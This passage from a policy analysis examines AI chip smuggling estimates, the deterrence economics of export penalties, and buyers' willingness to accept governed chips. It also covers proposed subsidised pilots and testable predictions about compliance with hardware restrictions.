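| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for one of its two calculations. That calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, using reports from journalists who contacted some of the sellers.

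Epoch AI's other calculation starts from public allegations and scales them up for undetected smuggling. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. The true share could easily be 10 or 60 percent. Large-scale smuggling is well established, but Epoch AI's range for the total runs from less than half the median to more than twice the median.

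#### Why the risk was worth taking

Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler would then make $500,000 to $1 million on $1 million of servers, before other costs. As a rough guide to the penalty, Applied Materials received a $252 million civil penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China, or twice the equipment's value (Fortune, 2026). At that rate and a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty on $1 million of servers is $500,000. Smuggling would at best break even at the lower resale price and would pay well at the higher one.

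This calculation leaves out prison, which individual smugglers also risk. The maximum sentence in the $300 million case is 20 years (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*), but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026 a court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

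Nvidia's refusal to support or repair diverted systems has not stopped the trade either, and buyers in China paid a premium for them. Threatening to cut off future supplies may work better on intermediaries. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers. An honest cloud company could lose years of orders this way, but a front company set up for one shipment has no future orders to lose.

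The deterrence research suggests improving detection before increasing penalties. A bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. On a penalty as large as Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, which should worry violators who rely on several colleagues to keep quiet.

Surprise inspections would help too. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was checking on servers that were supposedly still in storage but were already in China. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point is sound because advance notice gives a smuggler time to prepare.

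Most of the smuggling in these estimates happened before Nvidia required any cloud company to run its location software. Detection was weak then, so the estimates are limited evidence of how people would respond to regular location checks.

### Would buyers switch to unrestricted chips?

A buyer can also avoid the restriction legally by choosing another supplier. Suppose, again for illustration, that $100 spent on restricted chips buys as much computing as $140 spent on unrestricted ones. A company that loses 5 percent of its work to false refusals pays about $105 for the same useful work, so it keeps buying restricted chips. A security firm that loses half its work pays $200, so it switches to unrestricted ones. If the same computing cost only $102 on unrestricted chips, both would switch.

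The smuggling trade suggests that the gap between American and Chinese chips is still wide. China's government has pressed its companies to buy domestic chips, as it did after the H20 dispute, yet Tom's Hardware describes demand there for powerful Nvidia chips as "sky-high". People who pay up to double for a smuggled chip, with no repairs or support, evidently don't think the local alternatives are good enough. But they were evading a ban on buying the chips, and the chips had no lock that stopped them from working after they arrived. Their purchases therefore don't show that they would tolerate such a lock.

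In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, predicts that restricting access to AI without providing a supervised alternative will lead to more informal use, more dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a move to providers outside Western regulation. His evidence includes smuggling and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people evading a restriction, which makes the prediction of more informal use plausible, but they don't show people buying a rival's chips.

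Buyers have substitutes besides Huawei. Gomes points out that chips without governance features will keep running for years after restricted ones go on sale, and a company could buy the older chips second-hand. It could also rent computing power in another country. Chinese companies could generally do this legally in early 2026, although a Commerce Department rule began to limit it in November.

Restrictions are therefore unlikely to drive many buyers away from the best American chips while nothing comparable is available. Buyers who need only modest computing power can switch sooner, because older or slower chips are enough for them.

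### The case for subsidised pilots

Gomes argues that adoption, more than technical feasibility, is the main limit on hardware governance. He thinks the hard part is persuading chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to take part before a law requires them to.

One recent report supports him on location checks, though the chip industry association doubts they are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, as saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in saying so, nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require location software abroad makes his account more believable.

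Gomes's claim is less convincing for chips that judge what a program does. Ansari found that most of the advanced designs still lack working prototypes, so even willing owners could not adopt them today.

Gomes proposes pilot programmes in poorer countries, where development banks, bilateral agreements or a special fund would subsidise governed chips for health systems, farm advice and schools. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would check compliance and settle disputes, so that rich countries did not control everything. Smaller countries could share technical staff. Under light initial rules, chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and report in regularly. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability but keep running.

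A health ministry would probably accept this offer, because it gets scarce computing power cheaply and rarely wants to do anything the rules forbid. Its compliance would therefore be weak evidence of how an AI laboratory that trains large models every month would behave. A pilot would be more informative if some participants did work that the chips were likely to block by mistake. The subsidy should also end on a known date, because renewals at full price would show whether anyone wanted the governed chips without a discount.

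Commercial buyers may adopt a restriction without a subsidy if they get something else in return. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the new export rules would burden honest customers there. But he said his company would promise to use Nvidia's location software if that helped get its orders approved. In the model's terms, approval for more chips adds to V, because the company would lose it by refusing.

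### Three ways a restriction can fail

Owners can disable a restriction, buyers can choose hardware without it, or a government can repeal it. The precedents include examples of all three, and in some cases two happened at once.

| Failure | Earlier case | What it would look like for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Owners stripped the emissions controls from diesel pickups | Inspectors find chips running with the restriction disabled |
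| Purchase of other hardware | Customers bought fewer Keurig 2.0 brewers | Orders move to suppliers whose chips lack the restriction |
| Repeal | Congress ended the interlock requirement | A legislature or agency withdraws the rule while most chips still obey it |

A low rate of circumvention can hide the other two failures. For example, every restricted chip might work perfectly while customers buy fewer of them each year. Measures against one failure can also make another more likely. Severe fines for hobbyists might reduce circumvention but persuade voters that the rule is unjust. Tight remote control might stop smuggling but lead foreign governments to buy from another supplier.

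US chip restrictions have already changed quickly without any revolt by owners. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much computing power companies could ship to many countries, and in May it withdrew the rule. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* describes how President Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China in December 2025 in exchange for a 25 percent payment. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the 2026 defence package, would tighten the rules again by blocking sales of still more powerful chips to China for at least 18 months.

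Manufacturers have more influence over such decisions than most owners do. One bill would have given American customers priority for AI chips, but in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed it from the defence package. A restriction on AI chips could fail in the same way before it affected any owner.

### What would prove the predictions wrong?

The following predictions depend on conditions, and their thresholds are rough judgements.

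Large data centres will mostly comply if inspectors can arrive unannounced, penalties are substantial and the restriction rarely stops lawful work. At least nine in ten should leave the restriction working even after someone shares a tool for disabling it, because the tool would do little to reduce the risk of being caught and penalised. This prediction would be wrong if random inspections in the next two years found that more than a tenth had disabled the restriction. Complaints from cloud companies would not refute it, since companies can comply with rules they hate.

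Most foreign buyers outside China will accept a location check while American chips remain far ahead. It would count against this prediction if a large share of buyers in a country such as Malaysia switched to clearly slower Chinese chips soon after the check began, even though they could still get American ones. Ideally, researchers would compare these buyers with buyers in a similar country without the check, because prices and export limits also affect orders.

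A remote off-switch, by contrast, will probably lead buyers to choose a comparable chip without one, if a foreign government holds the keys and the other chip is available at a similar price. Government agencies will probably do so first. If buyers kept ordering the chip with the switch under those conditions, that would show they care less about foreign control than China's reaction to the H20 suggests.

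Consumer devices are the hardest case for a regulator. If about once a week a home computer blocks something its owner wants, and a free tool can remove the restriction, at least a tenth of owners will probably use the tool within two years. That figure is based mainly on the diesel pickups, whose owners had to pay for the products they used to remove restrictions. If fewer than 2 percent of a random sample had disabled the restriction, that would refute the prediction and suggest that conscience or inertia is stronger than assumed in the model.

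Under this model, nearly all owners would leave a restriction in place if it almost never interfered with ordinary use, even if it served only the public. Widespread removal of such a restriction would seriously undermine the whole model, because owners would be going to trouble or expense to remove something that hardly affected them, which would mean that many of them object to the control itself.
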